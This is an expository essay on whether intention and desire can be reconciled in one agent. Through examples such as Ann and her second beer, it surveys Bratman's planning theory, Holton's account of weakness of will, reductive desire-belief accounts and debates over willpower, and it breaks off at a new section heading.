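# Can Intention and Desire Be Reconciled in One Agent?

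## Desire, intention and what it would take to reconcile them

Philosophers explain why people act partly by their desires, which draw them towards things, and their intentions, which settle what they will do. People mostly intend what they want, but the two conflict when someone decides in advance what to do and then wants something else when the moment arrives. Philosophers, decision theorists and psychologists have studied this situation, and they disagree about whether one agent can combine desire and intention stably or whether conflict between them is unavoidable.

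Michael Bratman, the philosopher most responsible for the modern theory of planning, gives a much-discussed example, which *Resolution and Resolve* (Bruxvoort, 2023) quotes as representative of the literature. Ann likes to read after dinner and loves a good beer with her dinner, but after more than one beer she cannot concentrate on her book. Before dinner, she prefers one beer and the book to several beers and no book. Every evening, though, once she has finished the first beer, she briefly prefers a second one to reading. She does not experience this new preference as a compulsion.

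Suppose Ann decided beforehand to stop at one. The pull she now feels towards the second beer is a *desire*, a state that inclines an agent towards an outcome or action without settling what the agent will do. Her decision left her with an *intention*, which settles, for now, what she will do and guides her later thought and action. An intention has *stability* to the extent that it tends to persist and resist *reconsideration*, the reopening of a question that the intention had settled. Ann reconsiders if, after the first beer, she asks herself afresh whether to have another, and she may still stop at one. Ann is also a *planning agent*, one that forms partial plans in advance, fills them in and normally carries them out. Not everything that acts for a purpose is a planning agent. Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, allows that an animal may pursue its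 needs in the light of how it represents the world without ever planning.

Philosophers dispute what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory equates a desire with a disposition to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring about the thing desired. A person can have this disposition without acting on it, as when someone craves a mango but has none in the house and is unwilling to go shopping. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to the thing's appearing good, or to the way one's attention keeps returning to reasons in its favour. The definition above is loose enough to cover all of these, but the choice between them matters for Ann. If her desire is only a disposition to act, she can have it and still think the book better. If desiring the beer involves its coming to look good, her opinion about what is best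 is liable to change along with the desire. Bruxvoort thinks temptation works in this second way, by presenting the person with apparent reasons. The philosopher Richard Holton calls the result *judgement shift*, a temporary change, under temptation, in what the agent thinks it best to do. A *preference reversal* is a change in which of two options the agent prefers as one of them comes near, whether or not her judgement changes.

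### What an intention does

Some philosophers would reduce intention to a combination of desire and belief, but Bratman's planning theory (1987) treats it as a distinct attitude. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) summarises the theory, intention involves desire, but even the strongest desire falls short of intention because a person can have it without being committed to acting on it. An intention controls conduct, in that the person acts on it if it lasts until the time for action and nothing interferes. The person also tends to keep the intention without reconsidering it, and reasons from it about how to carry it out.

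Ann's plan for the evening is only partial, since it leaves open which book she will read and where. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, describes how such plans pose problems about means and preliminary steps, and filter the options that might solve those problems. If the book is at the office, Ann has to fetch it. If a friend proposes a late film, she has to rule it out because she cannot both go and read. She does not have to decide again whether reading is worth the trouble.

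The filter depends on a demand for consistency, which Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, states in a weaker and a stronger form. A person's intentions are *weakly consistent* if she could combine them all into one plan without internal contradiction. They are *strongly consistent*, relative to her beliefs, if she could combine them into a plan that is also consistent with those beliefs, so that (roughly) the whole plan could succeed while her beliefs are true. In Bratman's example, he wants to play basketball and to finish a paper on the same day, and knows he cannot do both. He can rationally have both desires, but it would be irrational to intend both, because intentions are for planning and nobody can arrange a day around a plan that includes both the game and the finished paper. Desires do not have to add up to a plan, and conflict need not weaken them. Ann, for example, can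 turn down the second beer and want it just as much afterwards.

Another demand is that someone who intends an end, and believes a certain step is necessary for it, either intend the step or give up the end. Bratman denies that such demands hold because intentions add extra reasons. If intentions worked this way, making a foolish decision could be enough to tip the balance of reasons in its favour. Ordinary reasons can also be outweighed, whereas the demand to take the necessary step or give up the end does not seem to be one consideration among many. On this account, Ann's decision changes which questions are open for her without making the book any better.

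Bratman argues that people need intentions, rather than acting at each moment on whatever they then want most, partly because they have little time and attention for reasoning. Always starting from scratch would therefore be a bad strategy. A *reward-maximising model*, a model agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward from where it now stands, does start from scratch, which would be far too much work for a person. People also need to predict what they themselves will do. Ann can promise to discuss the book tomorrow only if she can count on having read it tonight, and her friend relies on the same prediction. The encyclopedia's entry on intention adds a benefit that applies directly to the dinner example, which is that settling a matter early lets an agent decide for circumstances in which she will have no chance to deliberate or is likely to deliberate badly.

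None of this supports keeping an intention no matter what. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman stresses that people often keep an intention out of habit, without deciding to, and he assesses such habits largely by their consequences. A generally useful habit can still keep someone on a plan she should have dropped. Bruxvoort gives the example of athletes who follow a training plan so rigidly that they injure themselves or burn out.

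### Akrasia and weakness of will

If Ann orders the second beer, two different things may have gone wrong. One is *akrasia*, which is acting against one's own present judgement of what is best. Philosophers have generally called this weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) recounts that Plato's Socrates denied it could happen at all. Holton argued in 1999 that *weakness of will* is something else. In his sense, it is giving up a *resolution* too readily, where a resolution is an intention formed to withstand contrary desires that the agent expects. Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003) defines it more exactly as the unreasonable revision of a resolution in the face of the very desires it was supposed to defeat.

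Holton describes a man who is convinced that he ought to give up meat but goes on eating it. If he has never intended to stop, he is akratic, but few would call him weak-willed. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop and given in to every rare steak, he is weak-willed as well. Ann could be weak-willed without being akratic. Suppose she resolved to stop at one beer, but at the table she sincerely comes to think that a second would be better just this once. If she drinks it, she is not akratic, because she is doing what she now judges best. But she has still abandoned her resolution under exactly the pressure it was meant to resist.

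The word "unreasonable" matters in that definition. Holton imagines someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and who is extremely thirsty after one. Drinking then is not weakness, and holding out would be mere stubbornness. Alison McIntyre, as reported in the encyclopedia's entry on weakness of will, adds that the person's attempt at self-management has still failed, though persisting would be a worse failure. She also thinks that someone who breaks a resolution while admitting it was right, and so acts akratically, is usually more rational than someone who talks herself out of it first.

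In *What in the world is weakness of will?* (2012), May and Holton call it rash to have claimed that ordinary speakers use "weakness of will" only for broken resolutions, but they maintain that breaking a resolution is distinct from akrasia, or acting against one's best judgement. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) defends an Aristotelian view on which akrasia is the central failure and the weakness Holton describes is an unsuccessful attempt to deal with it. Yao's *Strong-willed Akrasia* (2017) raises the possibility that a person can be strong-willed in acting against their best judgement. These disputes are about which failure is more basic and which should be called weakness of will. They don't undermine the distinction between the two, so an experiment that measures broken resolutions does not thereby measure akrasia.

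### Three things "reconciled" can mean

Someone who asks whether intention and desire can be reconciled may be asking any of these:

- Can an agent form an intention without a supporting desire?
- Can an intention hold when desire turns against it?
- Would the agent, on reflection, approve of working this way?

According to the encyclopedia's entry on intention, most philosophers accept that intending to do something entails wanting to do it, in the sense of "want" that goes with trying to get. A man who keeps a tiresome promise may deny that he wants to, but he lacks appetite, not desire in this sense. Bruxvoort distinguishes the "placeholder" desire that accompanies any intention from a substantive one. If the placeholder merely comes along with the intention, it cannot be what supports it. The entailment therefore leaves open whether some substantive desire has to be there first, and whether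 it must be a desire for the act itself or could be a desire for some benefit of having the intention. Philosophers have to rely mainly on conceptual arguments and thought experiments to answer these questions, since it is hard to see what observation could pick out a placeholder desire apart from its intention.

Whether an intention can hold is partly a question of fact. Laboratory experiments and studies of daily life and addiction bear on whether and how people keep to their intentions when they want something else, provided the studies distinguish resisting temptation from not being tempted. A *commitment device* is an outside arrangement that removes or penalises an option the agent expects to be tempted by. If Ann keeps only one bottle of beer in the house, she will drink one beer without her intention being tested. Bratman says that Ulysses, tied to the mast, manages himself over time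 but does not govern himself while the sirens call.

The other part of the question is whether holding firm is rational, which counting successes can't answer. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) traces the difficulty to the common assumption that what is rational for an agent to do, given her own ends, depends on how she ranks her options at the time of action. On that assumption, Ann makes a mistake by refusing the beer. Hinchman (2017) raises the same problem about an agent who would abandon her intention if she deliberated again. Why should her earlier decision bind her when she has to act now? Thought experiments isolate this problem, and formal models show what follows from different answers to it.

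Approval on reflection concerns the whole arrangement, so an agent's success at dinner doesn't settle whether she approves. She might always keep to her plans and wish she did not, perhaps because she fears that settled intentions make her insensitive to changing moral reasons. Another agent might fail often and still be glad to be a planner. The most directly relevant work is philosophical argument about rationality and self-government, along with models of how well planners do by their own preferences. Experiments can help by showing the drawbacks of planning.

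### Optimists and pessimists

Optimists think intention and desire can be in stable harmony. They can grant that intentions normally grow out of desires, since on Bratman's account planning is a means to getting what people rationally want over the long run. They hold that an intention can survive a contrary desire and that keeping it can be rational. Bratman's reasons are that a standing policy may better represent where the agent stands than a passing preference does, and that she often knows she would regret giving in. Optimists also expect a reflective agent to approve of keeping the intention, because planning lets her govern her own life over time, which Bratman thinks is worth wanting for its own sake. The encyclopedia's entry on weakness of will cites work by Haug suggesting that people with a reputation for self-control enjoy a kind of motivational harmony, because they direct their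 attention in ways that stop conflicting desires from building up. This is good evidence that harmony is possible, but much weaker evidence that an intention can prevail over a strong desire, since strong conflicting desires seldom develop in these people.

Pessimists think the conflict is built in. They draw on several writers, not all of whom would accept the label. If an intention gets its force from desire, it should lose that force when the desire goes. Alida Liberman argues, against Holton, that whatever tempts someone towards an act also tempts her to reopen her resolution, and to drop any further intention not to reopen it. George Ainslie, who starts from how people discount delayed rewards, finds a pervasive tendency to prefer smaller, sooner rewards to larger, later ones, though he also thinks people can counter it with personal rules. Pessimists can also press a dilemma about reflective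 approval, which the encyclopedia's entry on intention sets out. Either the reasons for being a planner carry over to each planned act, and intentions create reasons for themselves after all, or they do not carry over, and it is good for Ann to be someone who acts irrationally at dinner. More radical critics, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, regard the special demands of consistency and coherence on intentions as a myth, with nothing behind them except the ordinary reasons for acting.

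Much of the disagreement is about how much authority Ann's preference at the table has over what she should do there. If she should always follow it, the pessimist has nearly won the argument over whether holding firm is rational. If not, the optimist still has to explain why an earlier decision should prevail, and Bratman himself warns that automatically favouring a prior policy would be a kind of "policy worship". Bruxvoort rejects the authority of the momentary preference without being an optimist about resolutions. She thinks moral philosophers have taken that assumption too uncritically from rational choice theory, but she doubts that resolutions can reliably hold off temptation. She advises becoming the kind of person whom the second beer does not tempt.

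## Arguments over whether intention is a state apart from desire

When Ann refuses a second beer, an intention may be prevailing over a desire, or one desire over another. Which description is right depends on what kind of state an intention is. Bratman treats it as a distinct attitude, while others think that a person with the right desires and beliefs already has the intention. The dinner is a poor test because Ann decides and acts within the hour. Suppose instead that she decides today to return a library book next Thursday after work. She has not yet put the book in her bag or looked up the opening hours, but something about her has changed, and philosophers disagree about what.

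### Davidson's change of mind

In 1963 Donald Davidson proposed that someone acts with an intention when a desire and a belief explain what she does. She wants to do something of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. A man who wants light and believes the switch will provide it flips the switch with the intention of turning on the light. He may also surprise a prowler he knows nothing about. Tolvanen (2019), in *Intentions in tension*, uses Davidson's example to show that one action can be intentional under some descriptions and unintentional under others.

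Davidson added that the desire and belief must cause the action, since a person can have one reason for doing something but do it for another. But he thought the phrase "the intention with which he did it" only redescribes the action in terms of what explains it, and doesn't refer to a further state of mind. Bratman (1992) calls this a "glue theory", on which intention is nothing more than the relations among actions, desires and beliefs. If it were correct, Ann's refusal would mean only that one desire had caused her to act and another had not.

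The library book is a problem for this theory because Ann has not yet done anything for a desire and belief to explain. Davidson called her condition *pure intending*, and by 1978 it had led him to change his view. He also saw the same difficulty in ordinary action, because almost everything people do takes time. Someone who has written only the first letter of a word intends to write the last but has not yet done so, much as Ann intends to act next Thursday. Once he accepted that there is a state of intending in cases like Ann's, Davidson saw no reason to deny that people are in the same state while they act.

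He did not think this state was a kind of wanting. He might want to go to London next week, and be able to go, without intending to, because the trip would interfere with other things he wanted more. He concluded that to intend an action is to judge it desirable outright, given what one believes about the future. Wanting something sweet, by contrast, corresponds to judging an action good insofar as it involves eating something sweet, and one can also judge the same action bad insofar as the sweet is poisonous. On this view, Ann's intention is her outright judgement that returning the book on Thursday is desirable.

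On this later view, a desire to go to the pub on Thursday can count against Ann's verdict without contradicting it, so intention and desire can easily coexist. But the view does little to explain why an intention should last. Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, and nothing stops the next report from replacing it. If temptation temporarily changes Ann's verdict, as in Holton's judgement shift, her intention changes at the same moment, so she has no intention left to help her resist.

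Akrasia is also a problem for Davidson's view that an intention is an unconditional judgement. A smoker may conclude that she ought to quit but decide to go on smoking. Davidson answered that her conclusion is only relative to the considerations she has taken into account, while her unconditional judgement favours smoking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this has convinced few philosophers, since it seems possible to judge unconditionally that quitting is better and still not intend to quit.

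### Building an intention out of desire and belief

Pure intending refutes the 1963 theory, but it doesn't show that intention is more than desire and belief, since Ann may have both today, before she has done anything. Tolvanen points out that a successful reduction has to explain human action using desire and belief in place of intention. Showing that intending involves desire and belief is not enough, because most opponents of reduction agree that it does.

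In 1973, Robert Audi proposed reducing intention to belief and desire. On his account, to intend an action is to believe that one will do it and to have an appropriate desire guiding one towards it. Ann, for example, intends to return the book next Thursday because she wants to and expects to. Mintoff (2022) notes in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* that, on this account, anyone who adopts an intention comes to want that action more than any other. If Ann comes to want to go to the pub more than she wants to return the book, she therefore no longer intends to return it.

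Wayne Davis objected that the desire and the belief might be unrelated. Ann might want to return the book but expect to do so only because her flatmate drags her to the library every Thursday. Davis therefore required that her desire to return it be her reason for believing that she will. The encyclopedia objects that the desire alone still motivates her, while the belief only represents what she is going to do.

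Wanting to do something and expecting to do it may not amount to intending it, even when the two are connected. Ann could want to return the book more than she wants anything else that evening, and expect from experience that she will act on this desire, while she is still considering whether to go. She has not made up her mind, so it seems wrong to say that she intends to go. Audi (1991), in *Intention, cognitive commitment, and planning*, defends his general approach against criticism by J. Garcia and describes intending as both a cognitive and a motivational commitment to action. The undecided Ann does seem to lack this commitment, and the dispute is over whether wanting and expecting are ever enough to supply it.

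Audi's requirement of belief also rules out intending long shots. According to the philosophy website Hist-Analytic, he holds that the important difference between hoping and intending is how likely the person thinks the outcome is. On this view, a basketball player who shoots from behind halfway as time runs out only hopes to score. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, disagrees. He imagines how upset the player's teammates would be if the player told them afterwards that he hadn't intended the ball to go in.

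Sinhababu belongs to the tradition of David Hume, in which desire drives action and reasoning serves it. He gives three conditions that together are enough for an intention. Applied to Ann, they are:

- She desires that the book be back at the library.
- She believes that a certain situation will arise, such as finishing work on Thursday, and that acting in a certain way then, such as walking to the library with the book, would make its return more likely.
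- If she came to believe that the situation had arisen, this desire and belief would cause her to start acting without further practical reasoning.

He identifies the intention with the desire itself, and treats the rest as background conditions that a desire must meet to be an intention. The motivational force behind an action is the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the action raises the probability of satisfying it. Suppose Ann's desire to return the book has a strength of 10 on an arbitrary scale, and walking to the library raises the probability of its return by 0.8, so the force is 8. If an opposing desire produced a force of 9, her desire would not move her and so would not be an intention.

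This account distinguishes Ann from someone still undecided, because that person would have to think further on Thursday. Opponents may feel that the third condition only describes what it is to have settled a question, but Sinhababu can reply that it does so without introducing another attitude. Tolvanen defends him against several older objections but criticises his reliance on what the agent would do if she believed something. King (2018), commenting on Sinhababu's later book in *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, also asks for a clearer account of intention.

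If Sinhababu is right, the conflict between intention and desire is a conflict between desires, one of which is already able to produce action. Whether the two can be reconciled then depends on how strong and steady each desire is.

### Ties, clashes and reopened questions

Bratman thinks intentions do things that ordinary desires do not. One of his arguments uses cases named after Buridan's ass, which stood between two identical bales of hay and had no reason to prefer either. Suppose two library branches are equally convenient for Ann, and she wants to go to each equally. She can still pick the northern branch and plan the rest of her evening around it. Since her desires were equal, picking that branch does not seem to consist in wanting to go there more.

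Bratman also used such cases against Davidson's later view. If Ann has to judge the northern branch better before she can intend to go there, she can't choose between the two. If she only has to judge it no worse, she could intend to take the book to both, though she knows she can return it only once. Eugene Chislenko defends the stricter requirement by suggesting that a person in this position can drift until one option stands out, as Buridan's ass might find itself slightly closer to one bale. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that this won't work for options too different to rank. For example, someone torn between two careers may remain just as torn after one employer slightly raises the salary.

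A reductionist can question whether the tie lasts. Sinhababu describes Tanya, who wants vodka and tequila about equally and changes her mind several times on the way to the bar. Small fluctuations in her desires, perhaps caused by something she sees, are enough to change her intention. On this view, Ann's choice of the northern branch should change just as easily until she has a new reason to prefer it, such as an arrangement to meet a friend nearby. Bratman would expect her choice to have some stability even before she has such a reason. Psychologists have looked for this stability in experiments modelled on Buridan's ass.

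Bratman also argues from the ban on conflicting intentions, which has no counterpart for desires. Sinhababu explains why people seldom break this ban by appealing to the beliefs that normally accompany intentions. Desire directs people's attention to whatever might satisfy it, including their own future actions, so someone who intends to do something usually comes to believe she will do it. Once Ann believes she will be at the library at six, she can't seriously plan to be elsewhere then. Similarly, someone who believes he won't be Pope at noon can't intend to issue a papal bull then.

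A belief about what one will do can rule out conflicting plans even without a present intention. In one of Sinhababu's examples, Mike has no desire at eight in the morning to go to the library, but he believes that a strange new intention will arise at noon and cause him to go. He therefore makes no other plans for noon. People do sometimes have conflicting plans. Tim, for example, intends to stay at a film from six to eight and also to be at a restaurant at seven. Sinhababu attributes this to contradictory beliefs about the evening, which are about as rare as conflicting intentions.

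This explains well why people seldom have conflicting intentions. But Bratman claimed that having them is irrational, and Sinhababu says he is not giving an account of what makes action rational. Sinhababu could appeal to the irrationality of the contradictory beliefs, but this would apply only when the person believes she will succeed at both things.

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman describes an ambidextrous man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. Both targets are difficult, there is a reward for hitting either, and he knows that the machines are linked so that he can't hit both. It makes sense for him to try for both. Suppose he hits the first target through his own skill. He seems to have hit it intentionally, but if he intended to hit it, he must equally have intended to hit the other, and he knew these intentions could not both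 succeed. Bratman concludes that he intended to try for each target without intending to hit either.

Hugh McCann complains that this creates too many states resembling intention. He would rather say that the player intends to hit both targets, and that good reasons can outweigh the demand for consistency. Sinhababu's conditions also seem to allow both intentions, since the player wants to hit each target and believes that aiming at it makes success more likely. But Bratman himself calls what guides the player towards the target a "guiding desire", so even on his theory people can achieve a goal intentionally by following a desire for it, without intending to achieve it.

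Bratman's remaining argument is that intentions resist reconsideration, and the philosopher Alonso agrees that desires differ from them in this respect. Michael Ridge, another reductionist, tries to account for this resistance by adding a desire not to deliberate further unless new information appears. Sinhababu objects that desires direct attention, so Ann would be watching her own thoughts for signs that she was about to deliberate again. She could also intend to return the book without this added desire, for example if she had a free afternoon and did not mind thinking the matter over.

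Sinhababu thinks that leaving an intention alone needs little explanation, because people don't constantly reconsider their beliefs either. He thinks philosophers should explain why people do reopen questions. In his example, Susie has thought carefully and intends to break up with Robert tonight, knowing exactly how he will plead with her. She learns nothing new when she sees him and feels his hands in her hair, but these vivid sensations make her desire for him much stronger. She decides that he is worth it even if he steals her money twice a week and spends it on cocaine.

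Bratman says only that people are disposed not to reconsider their intentions, and a disposition can fail, so Susie's change of mind doesn't refute him by itself. Sinhababu poses a more serious challenge, which is to explain why some intentions last longer than others. His own answer is that "stable intentions are made of stable desires." A hungry man may lose his intention to eat three pies once the first has filled him up. A politician's intention to establish universal health care can survive many setbacks because the desire behind it doesn't depend on her appetite or on what is in front of her.

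On this view, Ann's library plan is fairly secure if she has a steady desire to return the book. Her plan to stop at one beer is much less secure because her desire for another grows when the first glass is empty. If Sinhababu is right, deciding in advance can protect her only through its effects on her desires and beliefs. Bratman can allow that the decision itself adds some stability, but he then has to explain how a state distinct from desire works together with her desires, and whether it has any motivating force of its own.

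### Intending as already acting

Philosophers influenced by Elizabeth Anscombe reject the assumption, made by Bratman and eventually by Davidson, that intending is a mental state. If someone asks Ann why she is packing her bag, she might answer that she is returning a book or that she is going to return one. Anscombe denied that these answers differ sharply. It is also natural to say today that Ann is returning the book next Thursday. Michael Thompson develops this idea into a theory on which intending an action is being in progress towards completing it intentionally. The progress may be so slight that nobody would ordinarily mention it, and it does not guarantee success, since a person can be crossing the road and never reach the other side.

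The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two main arguments for Thompson's theory that intending is being on the way to doing something. The first is that people intend *to do* things, as the theory would lead one to expect. It is hard to restate "I intend to go home" as an attitude towards a state of affairs, because "I intend that I will have got home" suggests that the speaker doesn't mind whether she gets there by her own efforts. The second is that two ways of explaining actions seem closely connected. If Ann is packing her bag because she is returning the book, it seems to follow that she is packing it because she intends to return the book. Thompson can treat both as explanations by an action in progress.

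Some intentions are hard to fit into this picture. Someone can intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which requires no preparation. Someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route may take a wrong turn, and it is hard to explain how her walk is still directed at that route without mentioning her intention. People also intend *not* to be hit by a car, or to have either a drink or dessert but not both, and it isn't clear what action they are already performing. In Ann's case, the only change since her decision is that she is ready to act on Thursday, and opponents will say that this readiness is a mental state.

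On Thompson's view, a desire to go to the pub threatens to interrupt something Ann is already doing. The conflict need not be between two mental states. This makes harmony between intention and desire look quite ordinary, since people finish much of what they start despite distractions. But Ann could abandon the trip because she weakly gives in to the pub or because she sensibly finds a better use for the evening. She stops an action in progress in both cases, and the theory doesn't by itself explain why only the first is a failure.

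### Intending as believing

Anscombe also thought that someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing without having to observe it. Some later philosophers have used belief to explain intention itself. Paul Grice noticed that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not." People also commonly express an intention by saying "I am going to return it on Thursday", which sounds like a statement of what they believe will happen. Schwenkler begins *Intention as Belief* with the more natural opinion that intending to do something, believing one will do it and actually doing it are independent. A person might intend to stop at the bookstore on the way home without believing she will. He and Berislav Marušić nevertheless defend the view that intention is a kind of belief.

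In his early theory, David Velleman describes an intention as an expectation that helps bring about its own fulfilment. He holds that people have a general desire to know what they are doing, so once Ann expects to return the book, she has a motive to make that expectation true. Bratman objects that she would have the same motive to trip over a step if she expected to trip. Kieran Setiya requires that the belief be able to guide and motivate action through practical thought. Ann's belief about the book fits this requirement much better than a prediction that she will trip.

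These theories can easily explain why conflicting intentions are irrational, since contradictory beliefs already are. They can also explain part of the demand to take necessary steps. If Ann believes that she will return the book, and that she can do so only by taking the bus, she ought to believe that she will take the bus. Bratman replies that this doesn't explain why she should *intend* to take it, since merely predicting that she will take it would fix her beliefs just as well.

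Davidson thought the strongest argument against identifying intention with belief was that the two normally have different reasons. A fine for late return gives Ann a reason to take back a borrowed book, but it isn't evidence that she will. Grice objected that if deciding to act means forming a belief that one will act, without prior evidence, then deciding is "licensed wishful thinking". Velleman answers that Ann may form the belief if she knows that, once she has formed it, it will be true and she will have enough evidence for it. Critics respond that the same rule would let someone believe she can leap across a chasm if believing it would get her across. Setiya answers that people are entitled to such beliefs when they know how to perform the action.

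Some people also seem to intend things without believing they will succeed. Davidson imagined a man pressing hard to make ten carbon copies, with no idea whether he is succeeding. Setiya considers someone recovering from paralysis who tries to clench his fist behind his back. Because of such cases, Setiya weakens the belief requirement, so that intending an action need only make a person more confident of doing it than she would otherwise be.

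Sinhababu invents a counterexample even to the weaker requirement. Bridget often bounces in her chair without meaning to. A wizard falsely tells her that if she ever intends to bounce, she will stop moving and it will only seem to her that she is bouncing. He then summons a demon that eats anyone who isn't bouncing. Bridget bounces intentionally to save her life, but because she believes the wizard, she is almost certain that she is sitting still. She would have been more confident that she was bouncing if she hadn't intended to. The example is far-fetched, but it only has to show that intending to do something need not make a person more confident that she is doing it. Sinhababu agrees that intention and confidence usually go together, so he too would expect Ann to believe that she will return the book, but he thinks the belief results from her intention.

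If intending to do something requires believing that one will do it, expected temptation can undermine an intention in advance. If Ann has often failed to stop at one beer, her record is evidence that she will fail tonight, and if she believes she will fail, she may be unable to fully form the intention to stop. Marušić allows her to believe that she will stop without knowing that her intention will be effective, provided she knows that stopping is up to her. On Velleman's early theory, her desire to know what she is doing is part of what holds her to her intention, so her temptation is another conflict between desires.

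### What conceptual argument leaves open

Sinhababu offers his view as an account of how human psychology works, not as an analysis of the concept of intention. He accepts that aliens or angels might have intentions made of something other than desires and beliefs, so a coherent description of a separate state of intention doesn't refute him. Desires and beliefs *could* do everything Bratman wants from intentions, but that doesn't show that they do so in people.

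Individual examples don't decide the matter either, because each side can usually describe them in its own terms. If Ann keeps to her plan after losing her desire for the book, a reductionist can suggest that some other desire moved her, perhaps the desire to be someone who sticks to her plans. If she abandons the plan, Bratman can say that her disposition not to reconsider has failed. To make progress, both sides would need to measure her desires without relying on what she finally does. They could then check whether people who have decided to do something do it more often than people who want to do it just as strongly but have not yet decided.

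## Arguments over whether an intention can move someone against the strongest desire

Even if an intention is a separate state from any desire, it may have no power over what a person does. Many philosophers have accepted as a truism that people always do what they are most strongly motivated to do. Sripada (2012) calls this the Law of Desire in *How is Willpower Possible?*. In his version, someone who most wants to do something and believes she is free to do it will do it if she does anything intentionally.

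Suppose Ann has decided to stop at one beer. If her strongest desire when the glass is empty is for another, the principle that people act on their strongest desire implies that she will drink it, whatever she decided. If she most wants to go and read, she will read, and apparently would have done so without deciding anything. One reply is that her decision adds weight to reading. But then the decision is only one more motive, and it is hard to see why it shouldn't count as another desire. In *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, Pineda-Oliva takes desires to be motivating dispositions and responds to the objection that intentions and habits motivate people without being desires.

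Hugh McCann argued in 1995 that the principle that people always act on their strongest desire conflicts with treating intention as a distinct state. If the principle is true, an intention might only link the strongest desire to the action, and it would be simpler to drop intention from the theory and attribute its role to that desire. McCann considered two ways of avoiding this result and found neither adequate. He concluded that philosophers who have to choose should keep intention as a distinct state and give up the principle.

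Mele (1996), in *Motivation and Intention*, replied that an earlier intention can influence what people do even if they always act on their strongest motivation. Mele's preferred version of the principle is that people who act intentionally do, or try to do, what they are most strongly motivated to do at the time. This leaves open how they came to have that motivation. In one of his examples, someone decides on Wednesday to work late on Friday, and expects the pub to tempt him. He emails his friends about his decision, knowing that they will joke about him if he turns up. On Friday he is most strongly motivated to stay at work, as the principle requires, but partly because of what he decided on Wednesday.

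As Bratman points out, intentions can also settle ties between equally strong desires, where the principle is no help. So intentions can affect what someone does, but none of this shows that Ann can keep her intention while she is more strongly motivated to break it.

### Measuring the strongest desire

The blog post *Dimensions of Desire* (2008) argues that the principle is either trivial or false. If the strength of a desire is just its eventual effect on behaviour, the principle can't fail, but nobody can tell how strong a desire is until the person acts. Ann must have wanted the book more if she refused the beer, and the beer more if she drank it, whether or not her intention made a difference.

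The principle is trivial unless its defenders can identify some sign of a desire's strength besides the action itself. Mele distinguishes a desire's motivational strength, which is its power to cause action, from how intense it feels, so the most obvious sign may not measure the right thing. Sripada traces that power to several effects of desire. A desire draws attention to its object, makes the object more appealing, and may also carry something like a number that the systems that select actions use to rank it against other desires. Researchers could in theory look for these effects before anyone acts, which would make the principle an empirical claim that might turn out to be false.

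Randolph Clarke imagines what contrary evidence would look like. Abe judges one option better, but he daydreams about another, feels tempted by it, and by every sign seems to want it more. After a neurological change he does what he judges better, although he feels as tempted as ever and reports no change in his desires. Mele answers that daydreams and reports from after the action are weak evidence of Abe's motivation while he was acting, and that what he did is some evidence of what he most wanted. He allows that better contrary evidence might turn up. Mele's request for good evidence is fair, but if the action always outweighed every other sign, the principle would be trivial again.

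### Holton's three accounts of a kept resolution

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton compares three explanations of how people keep resolutions. His main example is a smoker who wants to quit soon but also wants each cigarette she is offered. She can smoke this one and still quit soon, so her desire to quit gives her no reason to refuse it, even if that desire is the stronger one. If she always acts on her strongest desire, she will keep putting off quitting.

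The first explanation uses only desires and beliefs. The smoker might have a strong desire to be resolute. Once she has picked a date, even an arbitrary one, smoking after it would frustrate this desire. Or she might come to believe that she will give up for good if she resists the next cigarette and never will if she doesn't. Holton credits this idea to Ainslie but doubts that a reasonable person would believe it, since many people succeed only after several attempts. He also thinks the required desire for resoluteness would be close to a fetish.

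Holton's main objection is that keeping a resolution doesn't feel like one desire outweighing another. If that were all that happened, he argues, it should feel like choosing from an attractive menu. But people who keep a resolution feel they are struggling to stick to something they have already decided. Giving in can bring shame or guilt, unlike the regret of having ordered the wrong dish. Holton adds that people who act against their inclinations show physical signs of effort, such as a faster pulse. These observations are weak evidence against the desire-and-belief account, because two strong desires might also produce a struggle, and Holton acknowledges some evidence that ordinary choosing has similar effects.

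A second explanation adds intentions as a separate kind of motivating state. The smoker's resolution can move her even after the desire that led to it has gone, and she keeps it if it is stronger than her craving. On this account, success should depend only on the strength of her resolution and her desires. Holton objects that reformed alcoholics relapse more often when they are depressed, anxious or tired, and that such states make resolutions of every kind harder to keep. He finds it simpler to suppose that these states impair a single ability than that they strengthen every temptation separately or weaken every resolution. Bad moods also make dieters want to eat more but tend to make other people want to eat less, so they don't seem to work by increasing appetite.

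Carruthers gives another reason for doubt in *The Will*, which summarizes ideas from his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*. He argues that intentions do not themselves vary in strength, though a person's values can support them to a greater or lesser extent. If he is right, the smoker's resolution has no strength of its own to compare with that of her craving.

Holton defends a third explanation, on which willpower is a separate faculty that people use, with effort, to avoid reconsidering their resolutions. If he is right, two smokers with equally strong cravings and resolutions may still differ in whether they hold out. A smoker has to think about cigarettes enough to notice if she is about to light one, but she can remind herself of her resolution without working through the case for smoking. Holton compares this to a request not to do a long multiplication, which is easy to obey even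 for someone who can't help thinking of the numbers. Once she reconsiders, she has suspended the resolution, and under strong temptation she may be unable to restore it.

But she also has to be motivated to use her willpower, which may seem to bring back the desire to be resolute. Holton answers that how fast he can run a mile depends on the state of his body as well as on how much he wants to. Similarly, a weak desire to be resolute may be enough for someone with strong willpower. This is a good answer if the faculty of willpower exists. Holton's evidence for it came partly from experiments in which willpower seemed to run out with use. Koi (2026), in *Attention and self-control*, notes that these effects have proved hard to distinguish from general fatigue. Holton also admitted that the experiments gave no evidence that willpower works by blocking reconsideration.

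### Resisting a desire while it is strongest

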